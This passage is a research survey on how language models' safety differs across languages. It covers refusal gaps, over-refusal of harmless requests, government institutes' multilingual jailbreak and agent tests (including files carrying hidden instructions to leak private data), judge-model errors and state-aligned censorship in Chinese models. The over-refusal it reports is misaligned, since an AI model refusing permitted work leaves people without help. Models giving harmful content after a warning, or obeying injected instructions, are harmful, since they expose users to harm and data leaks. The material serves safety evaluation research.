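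For *IndicSafe*, a study focused on South Asia, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in twelve languages with 6,000 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health. They found cross-language agreement of just 12.8 percent. If agreement required the same verdict in all twelve languages, it would fall that low even if each language independently departed from the usual verdict only about one time in six.

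### Answers too garbled to use

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without giving a useful answer. Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, including nonsense. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24 percent of the requests, but the attack success rate was 16 percent. Yong and colleagues counted unclear answers separately and found that these made up two-thirds of GPT-4's output in Hmong and Guarani. Often GPT-4 had only identified the language or translated the request.

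The clearest evidence is for Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, and used Claude Sonnet to classify the answers. The table shows how many answers fell into each category.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
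|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Llama rarely refused harmful requests in Somali, but most of its answers were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Aya complied with 17 harmful requests in English and 4 in Somali. Dahir, a native speaker, read the 30 Somali answers that counted as compliance and found nine coherent, all from Gemma.

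Dahir then tried 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32 percent of them, Llama and Aya to 2 percent and Qwen to none. Llama, Aya and Qwen can hardly hold a conversation in Somali, so their low refusal rates are better evidence of their poor Somali than of the danger they pose.

A garbled answer is still a failure when a Somali speaker writes about self-harm and gets neither help nor a clear refusal. Garbled answers are also poor long-term protection, because continued pretraining on Somali text could make one of these models fluent without adding refusals, and many of the unclear answers might then become usable. National projects that adapt a base model to a language it barely knows should test for this before releasing the weights.

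### Why refusals carry over only in part

Most safety data is in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a review of 144 safety datasets, of which 113 were exclusively in English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey, led by Yong, of nearly 300 publications on language-model safety. According to that summary, the gap between research on English and on other languages is widening, even widely used languages get very little attention, and researchers often document poorly which languages they studied. Reviews also tend to put African languages in a single "low-resource" group, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

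A safety dataset that includes a language may still leave out whole subjects in that language. Onuoha and colleagues audited safety datasets language by language and found no natively written examples on self-harm or sexual content in the African languages they studied.

Even with equal safety data in every language, a model would still know some languages better than others. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, trace the bottleneck to pretraining, which comes before safety training. *MPO* (2025) tested three small models on 100 translated safety questions and found that they preferred safe answers to unsafe ones by a smaller margin in lower-resource languages. This margin partly tracked the attack success rate.

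Researchers have also looked inside models to see whether refusal works the same way in every language. As a model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives what researchers call the refusal direction. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of the languages they examined were nearly parallel, and that a direction found with English prompts also controlled refusals in other languages. The models had apparently learned one way to refuse and used it across languages.

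The weak point seems to be recognising that a request is harmful in the first place. Wang and colleagues measured how well activations separate the two kinds of request, using the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance from one request to the others of its own kind, and b is the average distance to requests of the other kind. A score near 1 means the two groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.50 in English, 0.24 in Thai, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.22 in German. A request in Thai, Chinese or German is therefore more likely than one in English to fall where the groups overlap, and the model may not refuse it.

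This explanation does not fully account for Yoruba. The same model complied with 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5 percent in German, yet Yoruba had the higher score, at 0.32. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests are tightly clustered but still poorly separated from the harmless ones, and that the score does not capture this poor separation well.

The claim that refusal is universal also needs qualifying, because Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original study. Ivanova found that the refusal direction for Belarusian lines up closely with the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba differ substantially from it. Separation followed much the same order, from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and less than 0.09 in the other three. Ivanova tested only one model and a few languages, but the results fit the compliance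 rates. English safety training helps in languages that the model already connects closely to English, but does little where that connection is weak.

Adapting a model to a new language can weaken its refusals further. None of these studies tested the same model before and after continued pretraining, so they can't show how large the effect is. The closest is the comparison of SEA-LION with its base models, which found no clear loss of safety.

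### Refusing harmless requests

The two models with the smallest gaps, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5, differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues paired their harmful requests with similar harmless ones. gpt-oss-20b refused 32 percent of the harmless requests based on HarmBench and 45 percent of those based on WildGuard, while Qwen3.5 refused 3.5 and 17 percent. Apertus 1.5 refused 25 and 30 percent, compared with 10 and 12 percent for the first Apertus of the same size, so part of its improvement in safety may come from refusing more requests of every kind. These rates are probably overestimates, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65 percent of the cases they checked.

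A model can also answer and quietly leave things out. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open-weight models with copies whose refusals had been disabled. They used 1,800 harmless requests that sound sensitive, spread over six languages, and had GPT-5-mini pick the more helpful of each pair of answers. They define the cost of safety training in language L as

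Cost(L) = P(the copy without refusals gives the more helpful answer, in language L)

Safety training made Gemma 3's and Qwen2.5's answers less useful, and the loss was greater in the other languages than in English. The difference between languages was smaller for Llama 3.3. In many cases, the versions with and without safety training both answered, but the safety-trained version gave fewer practical details and covered less ground. Counting refusals would miss this loss.

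The paper's results do not support its summary's conclusion that the cost is consistently higher for speakers of other languages. With Qwen3 32B, the cost was 57 percent in English and between 44 and 47 percent in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute the gap to safeguards that fail to activate outside English. In a more controlled experiment, they trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of the examples were English safety data. English again had the highest cost, at 58 percent compared with an average of 42 percent for four other languages. Whether the cost is higher in English or in other languages evidently depends on the model and how its developer trained it.

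Wrongful refusals of everyday questions are rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four closed models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5 percent in Swahili and 2 percent (8 of 400) in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall. *AfriGuard* (2026) also reports few refusals of safe prompts in African languages.

### Remedies and what they cost

Training a model on safety examples in more languages can reduce its unsafe answers. In 2023, Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT generate multilingual safety examples, then trained it on them. The share of unsafe answers fell by about 6 percentage points on plain requests and 21 points on jailbreaks. They also found that more safety training made the model less useful.

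Neuwinger and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale, with data in 44 languages. They fine-tuned four small models on a mix of refusals, answers to harmless requests and general instructions, then trained them to prefer the better of their own answers. The table shows results for each released model before and after this training, in percent. The first two result columns are averages over many languages.

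| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 61.6 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 70.2 → 64.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 67.1 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 72.0 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

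Safety improved substantially for three of the four models, and languages missing from the training data improved almost as much as the others. Both Apertus models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, while Olmo became much more likely to do so. All four models scored lower in mathematics, with Llama dropping more than 15 points. The team suspects that the general instruction data it mixed in caused the drop. If so, a developer with better data could avoid much of it.

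The safety gains may be smaller than they appear, because the same process produced the training examples and the test. On Aya's red-teaming prompts, which come from outside the project, all four models had unsafe rates of about 2 percent or less before the extra training, so they had little room to improve. On a separate test of toxic language, Llama and the first Apertus got slightly worse.

The number of languages the data needs to cover depends on the model. Krasnodębska and colleagues took copies of Llama 3.1 with refusals disabled and retrained them on different data mixes. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, over twelve languages.

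| Safety data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

They conclude that English data is not enough. The results for the large model support this, although the mix of all twelve languages also had twelve times as many examples. In the small model, English data alone did better than the full mix, but the English data also made the model much less likely to reply in the user's language, by nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. General knowledge barely declined under any of the mixes.

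A national team building a bilingual model needs safety data in both languages, not only its own. Training the small Llama on Latvian safety examples alone left attack success rates of 8 percent in Latvian and 35 percent in English, while training it on English examples alone lowered the Latvian rate to 6 percent.

Filters are an alternative that doesn't change the model's weights. The AfriGuard project built a safety filter and a refusal detector for African languages. Breeze Guard is a filter for Taiwanese Mandarin, and its developers argue that such a filter needs local knowledge from pretraining, not just translated safety data. An operator can also translate requests into English first. In the AfriGuard tests, models refused more of the unsafe prompts in English translation than in the original languages. Translation can also improve answers. When Krasnodębska and colleagues routed requests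 through EuroLLM-9B, the small Llama's answers in lower-resource languages became more fluent and correct, but the large Llama's improved little. Filters and translation work only where a service's operator chooses to use them.

Merging changes the weights themselves. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe earlier work by Bhardwaj and others, who repaired fine-tuned models by adding a "safety vector", a set of adjustments v, to their weights θ:

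θ_new = θ + v

Merging a model with the base developer's chat version takes far less computing than retraining it. INSAIT and AI Singapore already do this to preserve general abilities, and it may also preserve some refusals. But if the chat version did not reliably refuse harmful requests in Bulgarian or Burmese, merging can't be expected to improve that, and the team would still need safety data in the language.

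## A joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages

Most recent laboratory studies rely on a model judge, and few measure how well the judge works in each language. In early 2025, government AI institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages and had both a model judge and human speakers grade the answers. Singapore led the exercise for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Institutes and government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom also took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, which the institutes first published in June 2025.

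### How the institutes ran the test

The institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, but their results label the models A and B without disclosing which is which. The report lists both at 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is right for Gemma but far too low for Mistral Large, which has 123 billion. Singapore ran all the tests. Because the weights are public, Australia and Japan could repeat the Mandarin and Japanese tests in their own computing set-ups.

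| Harm | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | CyberSecEval (Meta) |
| Privacy | 148 | AILuminate (100), AnswerCarefully (48) |
| Intellectual property | 100 | AILuminate |
| Violent crime | 100 | AILuminate |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | AILuminate |
| Total | 699 | |

AILuminate is a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and AnswerCarefully comes from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. A typical jailbreaking prompt gives the model a rule, such as keeping a password secret, followed by text meant to make the model break it.

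The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated the prompts by machine and by hand, and native speakers checked the results. Under the guidelines, translators were supposed to leave personal names, code and ciphers unchanged, but names in the Cantonese and Telugu prompts were still converted into the local script. Canada, which handled Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, used Microsoft's translator and then had native speakers correct the text. The Cantonese needed heavy correction because the software repeatedly switched to Mandarin. Canada prepared only 148 prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi, none of them jailbreaks, so the overall scores for these two languages leave out the hardest category.

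A third model, unnamed in the report, assessed whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then answered the same two questions, and their answers overrode the model's wherever the two differed.

### Where English did better and where it did worse

The annotators accepted an average of 85.1 percent of Model A's answers and 73.7 percent of Model B's. In every language, the rate was above 80 percent for Model A and above 60 percent for Model B, and within about 10 to 15 percent of the English rate. Rates were usually slightly higher in English, even compared with Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of text online.

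Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest category, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Protection of intellectual property was the strongest category in most languages. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. The rate of acceptable answers in English was about 8 percent below that of the best language for Model A and 14 percent below for Model B. In English, the models often gave a warning and then helped anyway, for example with tips on finding someone's home address from an IP address.

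The table shows how three languages compared with English, according to the institutes that analysed them. Where a cell has two figures, there is one for each of the two models.

| Language | Jailbreaks | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 63.7% succeeded, against 26.3% in English; 33%, against 23% | 91.7% acceptable, against 89.6% (one model) |
| French | 8 to 10 points worse than English | 6 to 8 points better than English |
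| Korean | 98 succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English | — |

In the French tests, the type of jailbreak mattered more than the language. Both models handled over 90 percent of "token smuggling" attacks acceptably, but only 20 percent of attacks that manipulated the format of the answer. Some responses were acceptable only by accident. One prompt told the model to avoid technical subjects and then asked it to decode a cipher about the first moon landing. The model tried to comply, but decoded the text as a question about the world's largest country, so the answer counted as acceptable.

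Refusal rates are a poor measure of safety here, because an answer could be acceptable without being a refusal. The two models refused 44 and 23 percent of the AILuminate prompts in Mandarin, and 38 and 56 percent in Japanese. In Farsi, the models often explained the problem first and declined later, or only offered a legal alternative. Canada's annotator thought this might reflect manners in Farsi-speaking communities, where a blunt refusal can seem rude.

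Many answers were not in the language of the prompt. One model answered more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English, and one model answered 62 percent of the Japanese AILuminate prompts in English. In Cantonese, one model replied in English half the time and in Mandarin 42 percent of the time. These results therefore show more about how models react to requests in languages such as Telugu and Cantonese than about how safely they write in those languages.

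### How often the judge and the humans disagreed

The judge's scores at first looked fairly similar across languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the exercise. Human reviewers then found errors in several of the scores.

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed |
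|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

Most often, the model gave a warning followed by harmful content, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, one model gave step-by-step instructions in English in response to a Telugu prompt about making a deepfake advertisement without permission. The judge passed the answer because it ended with a short section on ethics.

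Japan's institute published a full breakdown for the 400 AILuminate prompts.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers humans found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement about acceptability | 10% | 4.8% |

The last row makes the judge look much better than it was. The judge disagreed with people on fewer than 5 percent of the second model's answers, but it missed almost two-thirds of the unacceptable ones. A judge that accepted every answer would have disagreed with people on only 7.5 percent. Japan's institute sees promise in the judge as a screening tool because it raised no false alarms. But a screening tool should catch nearly every bad answer, even if it also flags some good ones for people to review, and this judge missed most of the bad ones.

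In Kiswahili, the judge sometimes made the opposite error and marked safe answers as unsafe. It also gave different verdicts on two nearly identical ballads about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition. The gunslinger was called Caleb in the English ballad and had an Afghan name in the Farsi one.

The disagreement rates also depend on the human annotators. Farsi and Telugu each had one annotator. Korea had four reviewers, who often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which probably moved their own verdicts closer to the judge's. In French, the annotators and the judge agreed on acceptability 97 percent of the time but disagreed more often about what counted as a refusal, so the 8.3 percent in the table may mostly reflect disagreements about refusals.

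### An invented example of a false gap

As an example with invented figures, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in each of two languages, and 10 percent of the answers in each are truly harmful. The judge catches 90 percent of the harmful answers in both languages, but it wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless answers in the first language and 15 percent in the second.

| | First language | Second language |
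|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Reported harmful rate | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The judge reports a gap of nine points although the model is equally safe in both languages. In general, if p is the true harmful rate, s the share of harmful answers the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

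r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

An evaluator who knows s and f can work back to the true rate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

This gives 10 percent for both languages. To estimate s and f, people have to grade a sample of answers in each language, and preferably for each model. In the Japanese results, the judge caught 51 percent of the first model's unacceptable answers. Applying that figure to the second model would correct its reported rate from 2.8 to 5.4 percent, which is still below the 7.5 percent that humans found.

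Checking model judges against people takes a lot of work. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) used more than 20,000 human judgements to calibrate model judges on three tasks in eight languages.

### The later test of agents

The network's next joint exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. All the tools were simulated.

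| | Lowest language | Highest language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, larger closed model | 33% | 57% | 46% |
| Pass rate, smaller open-weight model | 14% | 35% | 23% |
| Humans and first judge disagreed | 15% | 36% | — |
| Humans and second judge disagreed | 23% | 41% | — |

English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, at about 40 percent, but this lead came from the closed model. A failure did not always mean that the agent did harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. Translation added failures, because a tool could break if the translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code.

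Judges and humans disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement in the chat test, so a judge that works for chat may not work for agents in the same language. The judges were usually more lenient than humans, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. A judge that is lenient in one language and strict in another can create a false gap like the one in the invented example. Some of the overall rise in disagreement may come from a better procedure, since the institutes now kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet.

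There seems to have been no 2026 round. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published exercise after the one on agents. After a meeting in December 2025, the network changed its focus and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it published guidance instead of a new test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It excludes refusal testing, so it doesn't directly cover the kind of test the institutes ran in ten languages. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for further guidance.

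Adan and colleagues also examined who did what in the joint tests. The lead institutes ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya first graded answers and later wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the records don't show it running a model in any exercise. No Indian institute took part, although the tests included Telugu and Hindi. The people best placed to notice the judges' errors in these languages therefore had little control over the judges. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors.

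### Translated prompts and local prompts

Translation can change a question that evaluators mean to keep the same in every language. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin* ("copy"), which sounds much more innocent. A difference between the English and Malay answers could therefore come from the choice of verb.

Other prompts kept their meaning but made little sense locally. AnswerCarefully includes a question about whether a named pupil at a Japanese high school is Ainu, an indigenous minority. In Telugu, one model garbled the names of the pupil and the school into "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School" and then refused to give private information. That counts as a refusal but shows little about how the model would protect a Telugu speaker's privacy. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's works no longer tested anything harmful in Cantonese,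 because the annotator judged answers by Canadian law and pointed out that the works are out of copyright in Canada.

Locally written prompts avoid these problems, but they make languages harder to compare. If the Kenyan prompts concern phishing and the French ones tax fraud, a difference in scores may come from the subject. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) describes the same conflict between comparability and specificity in European benchmarks. Canada's institute wants future tests to take more account of regional context, while Korea's wants prompts general enough not to depend on it.

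A good test would include both kinds of prompt and report their results separately. Carefully adapted translations suit comparisons between languages, while local prompts are better for finding dangers that nobody thought of in English. Local experts can decide what counts as dangerous, as they decided what counted as bias in Singapore's red-teaming challenge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the same answer can be low-risk in one country and dangerous in another, depending on each country's infrastructure and institutions.

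### What a regulator could learn

Sampling error alone rules out many conclusions. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the usual 95 percent margin is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

On private information, Japanese scored 91.7 percent and English 89.6 percent, a difference of one answer out of 48. The margin of error is about 8 points for each of these scores and for an agent's pass rate of 46 percent on 156 tasks. The main results in both exercises come from a single run per language, so they also include some chance variation in the models' answers.

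One model's 37-point gap between jailbreak rates in Japanese and English is much more reliable. It is far larger than the margin of error of about 6 points on each rate, although Japan's figures came from automated grading. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to investigate a gap like this, or test it again with human graders. But it could not identify the model from these reports, because the institutes do not say which results are Mistral's and which are Google's. They also warn that the exercise does not show whether either model is fit for release.

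The most useful lesson for a regulator is that a claim of equal safety in twelve languages means little without the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate in each one. The developer should also report how many speakers checked the answers and how often the model replied in the language of the prompt. The EU's AI Act does not require tests in several languages, but the Commission could request these figures from a developer that claims to have run such tests.

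### How AILuminate compares

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark has far more prompts than the joint test but covers fewer languages. It has over 24,000 prompts per language in 12 hazard categories, and half of the prompts are secret so that developers can't train on them. MLCommons publishes grades for English and French. According to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Simplified Chinese has a demonstration version with anonymous scores. When MLCommons added French in February 2025, it promised Chinese and Hindi later that year, but its benchmark page still lists support for both as in development.

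A group of specially trained safety models judges the answers, and most grades depend on a comparison with a reference system. A model is "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many harmful answers as the reference, and "Fair" if it gives more than one and a half times as many. False alarms can distort this ratio. To continue the invented example, suppose a model gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time and the reference 3 percent, a ratio of 3.3, so the model should get a "Poor". If the safety models catch 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones, they would report 13.5 and 7.6 percent, a ratio of 1.8, and the model would get a "Fair". If they raise more false alarms in another language, the same model could get a better grade there without being safer.

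MLCommons is also moving away from translation. Its *Expanding AILuminate* describes research in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, with more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images. Native speakers check that the prompts fit local concerns, and the researchers adapt the hazard categories to each region. Singapore's IMDA and Korea's AI Safety Institute are partners.

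## Chinese open-weight models that answer differently by language

The institutes' joint tests covered crime, privacy and fraud but not politics. Some Chinese open-weight models answer political questions differently depending on the language. According to CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Chinese answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with only 7 percent for its English answers. American models also give different political answers in Chinese and English, though they rarely refuse to answer.

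### What CAISI measured

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones. The political part used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI scores a model by the average share of CCP talking points that its answers agree with:

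S = (1/N) Σ k_i / n_i

Here N is the number of questions, n_i is the number of talking points listed for question i, and k_i is how many of them the answer agrees with. An answer that agrees with one of four talking points counts as 25 percent. A flat refusal agrees with none, so a model that refused every question would score zero.

DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for repeating inaccurate or misleading narratives, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The test had 190 questions, so V3.1's slightly higher English score than the American models' could be chance, but the gap between its Chinese and English scores is probably real. Overall, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many such narratives as the American ones.

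CAISI expanded the questions and talking points for its test of Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. It also added Spanish and Arabic, and found very little censorship in either. In Chinese, Kimi scored about the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

Three later CAISI evaluations, one of them joint with UK AISI, give no results on political content, so they don't show whether these newer models behave like Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) added security and safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks. The centre has been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still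 lists "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems among the things the centre should assess.

CAISI is part of a government that competes with China in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also chose the questions and decided which narratives count as misleading. In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Gao and Huang (2026) object that American reports deliberately link Chinese models with security and ideology. These are good reasons to check CAISI's results against other studies. Academic researchers have also found more censorship in Chinese models than in American ones.

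A private test of newer models found more mixed results. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions in several languages to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. Asked in English whether China violates human rights, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited evidence from the United Nations and others. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority, or presents the Chinese government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. These criteria measure political position more than accuracy, so a true statement that favours Beijing could raise a model's score.

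### Refusing, repeating and leaving out

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the most detailed academic comparison. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The refusal rates below are percentages for questions in Chinese. An answer counts as completely inaccurate if it lacks the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested.

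| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36 | 22 |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32 | — |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10 | 8 |
| Five American models (2023–25) | 0 to 3 | 6 to 10 |

BaiChuan refused far more often than any other model, but its rate of inaccurate answers was within the range of the American models. DeepSeek refused less often than BaiChuan but gave inaccurate answers more often. Ranking these two models by refusals would therefore put them in the wrong order for a user who mainly worries about false answers.

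Some inaccurate answers disputed the premise of the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Others left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that said the government manages the internet in accordance with the law but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A few were made up, such as one that described the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist.

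A model can also give a long answer that only repeats official positions. China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek R1-0528 often answered sensitive questions with template slogans about a "community of shared destiny" and the leadership of Xi Jinping. Earlier versions of R1 sometimes did this too, but where possible they tried to answer as thoroughly as ChatGPT.

The form of censorship can change with the language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models mostly refused outright in English, while in Chinese they often sent the user to official channels or gave answers too hedged to help. Such deflections made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would miss most of this difference.

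*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar split in nine models that accept images, including some from outside China. All nine used more state-aligned framing when prompted in Chinese, by 3 to 26 percentage points, and two models used as judges agreed on the direction of the difference for every model. Refusals did not follow this pattern, and several models refused more often in English.

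Chinese government positions can also appear in answers about other countries. CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia, asked models about politics, human rights and minorities elsewhere. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party (CCP) messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question concerned. Some answers did not discuss the country in question at all. CEIAS found significant CCP framing in 24 percent of answers in English, and the share more than doubled when the language changed. For a government that wants a model to answer questions about its own minorities, this framing matters more than its answers about Taiwan.

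These studies disagree about how much a prompt's language affects the answer. Kimi's CAISI score in Chinese was almost four times its score in English. Pan and Xu also found more refusals in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with over 100 prompts, gave almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The studies used different models and counted different behaviours, which could explain much of the disagreement. Filters in the chatbots could explain some of the rest, since a service can block the same topics in every language.

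### Downloaded weights and hosted apps

For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. It warns that tests of the developers' hosted versions could give different results. Pan and Xu used the developers' APIs for their main study, so their refusal rates could partly reflect filtering outside the model. When they tried chatbots by hand, they also saw services end and delete whole conversations.

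A hosted service can check the question before the model receives it, check the answer as the model writes it, and remove results from a web search. Sometimes a nearly complete answer reaches the user's device before the service blocks it. A downloaded copy has none of these filters, so only the refusals and slant trained into its weights remain.

A tester can check whether a refusal comes from the model's weights or from the service by putting the same question to the app and to a downloaded copy of the same version. If the app blocks the question and the copy answers it, the cause is a filter or an instruction that the service adds. If the copy also refuses without any special instructions, the refusal comes from the weights. Moonshot's own app may therefore give Spanish speakers different answers, even though Kimi K2 Thinking is only weakly censored in Spanish.

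### Training text, tuning and legal tests

A model could favour official positions because its training text does, or because its developer tuned it to. The tests that Chinese law requires before release, described in an earlier section, give developers a reason to tune models this way.

The best evidence on training text comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for passages closely matching news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of that part, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

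Researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on different Chinese texts. After only 6,400 articles scripted by the state, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of cases. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text had weaker effects. The original model and a version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both called China an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. The effect also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese.

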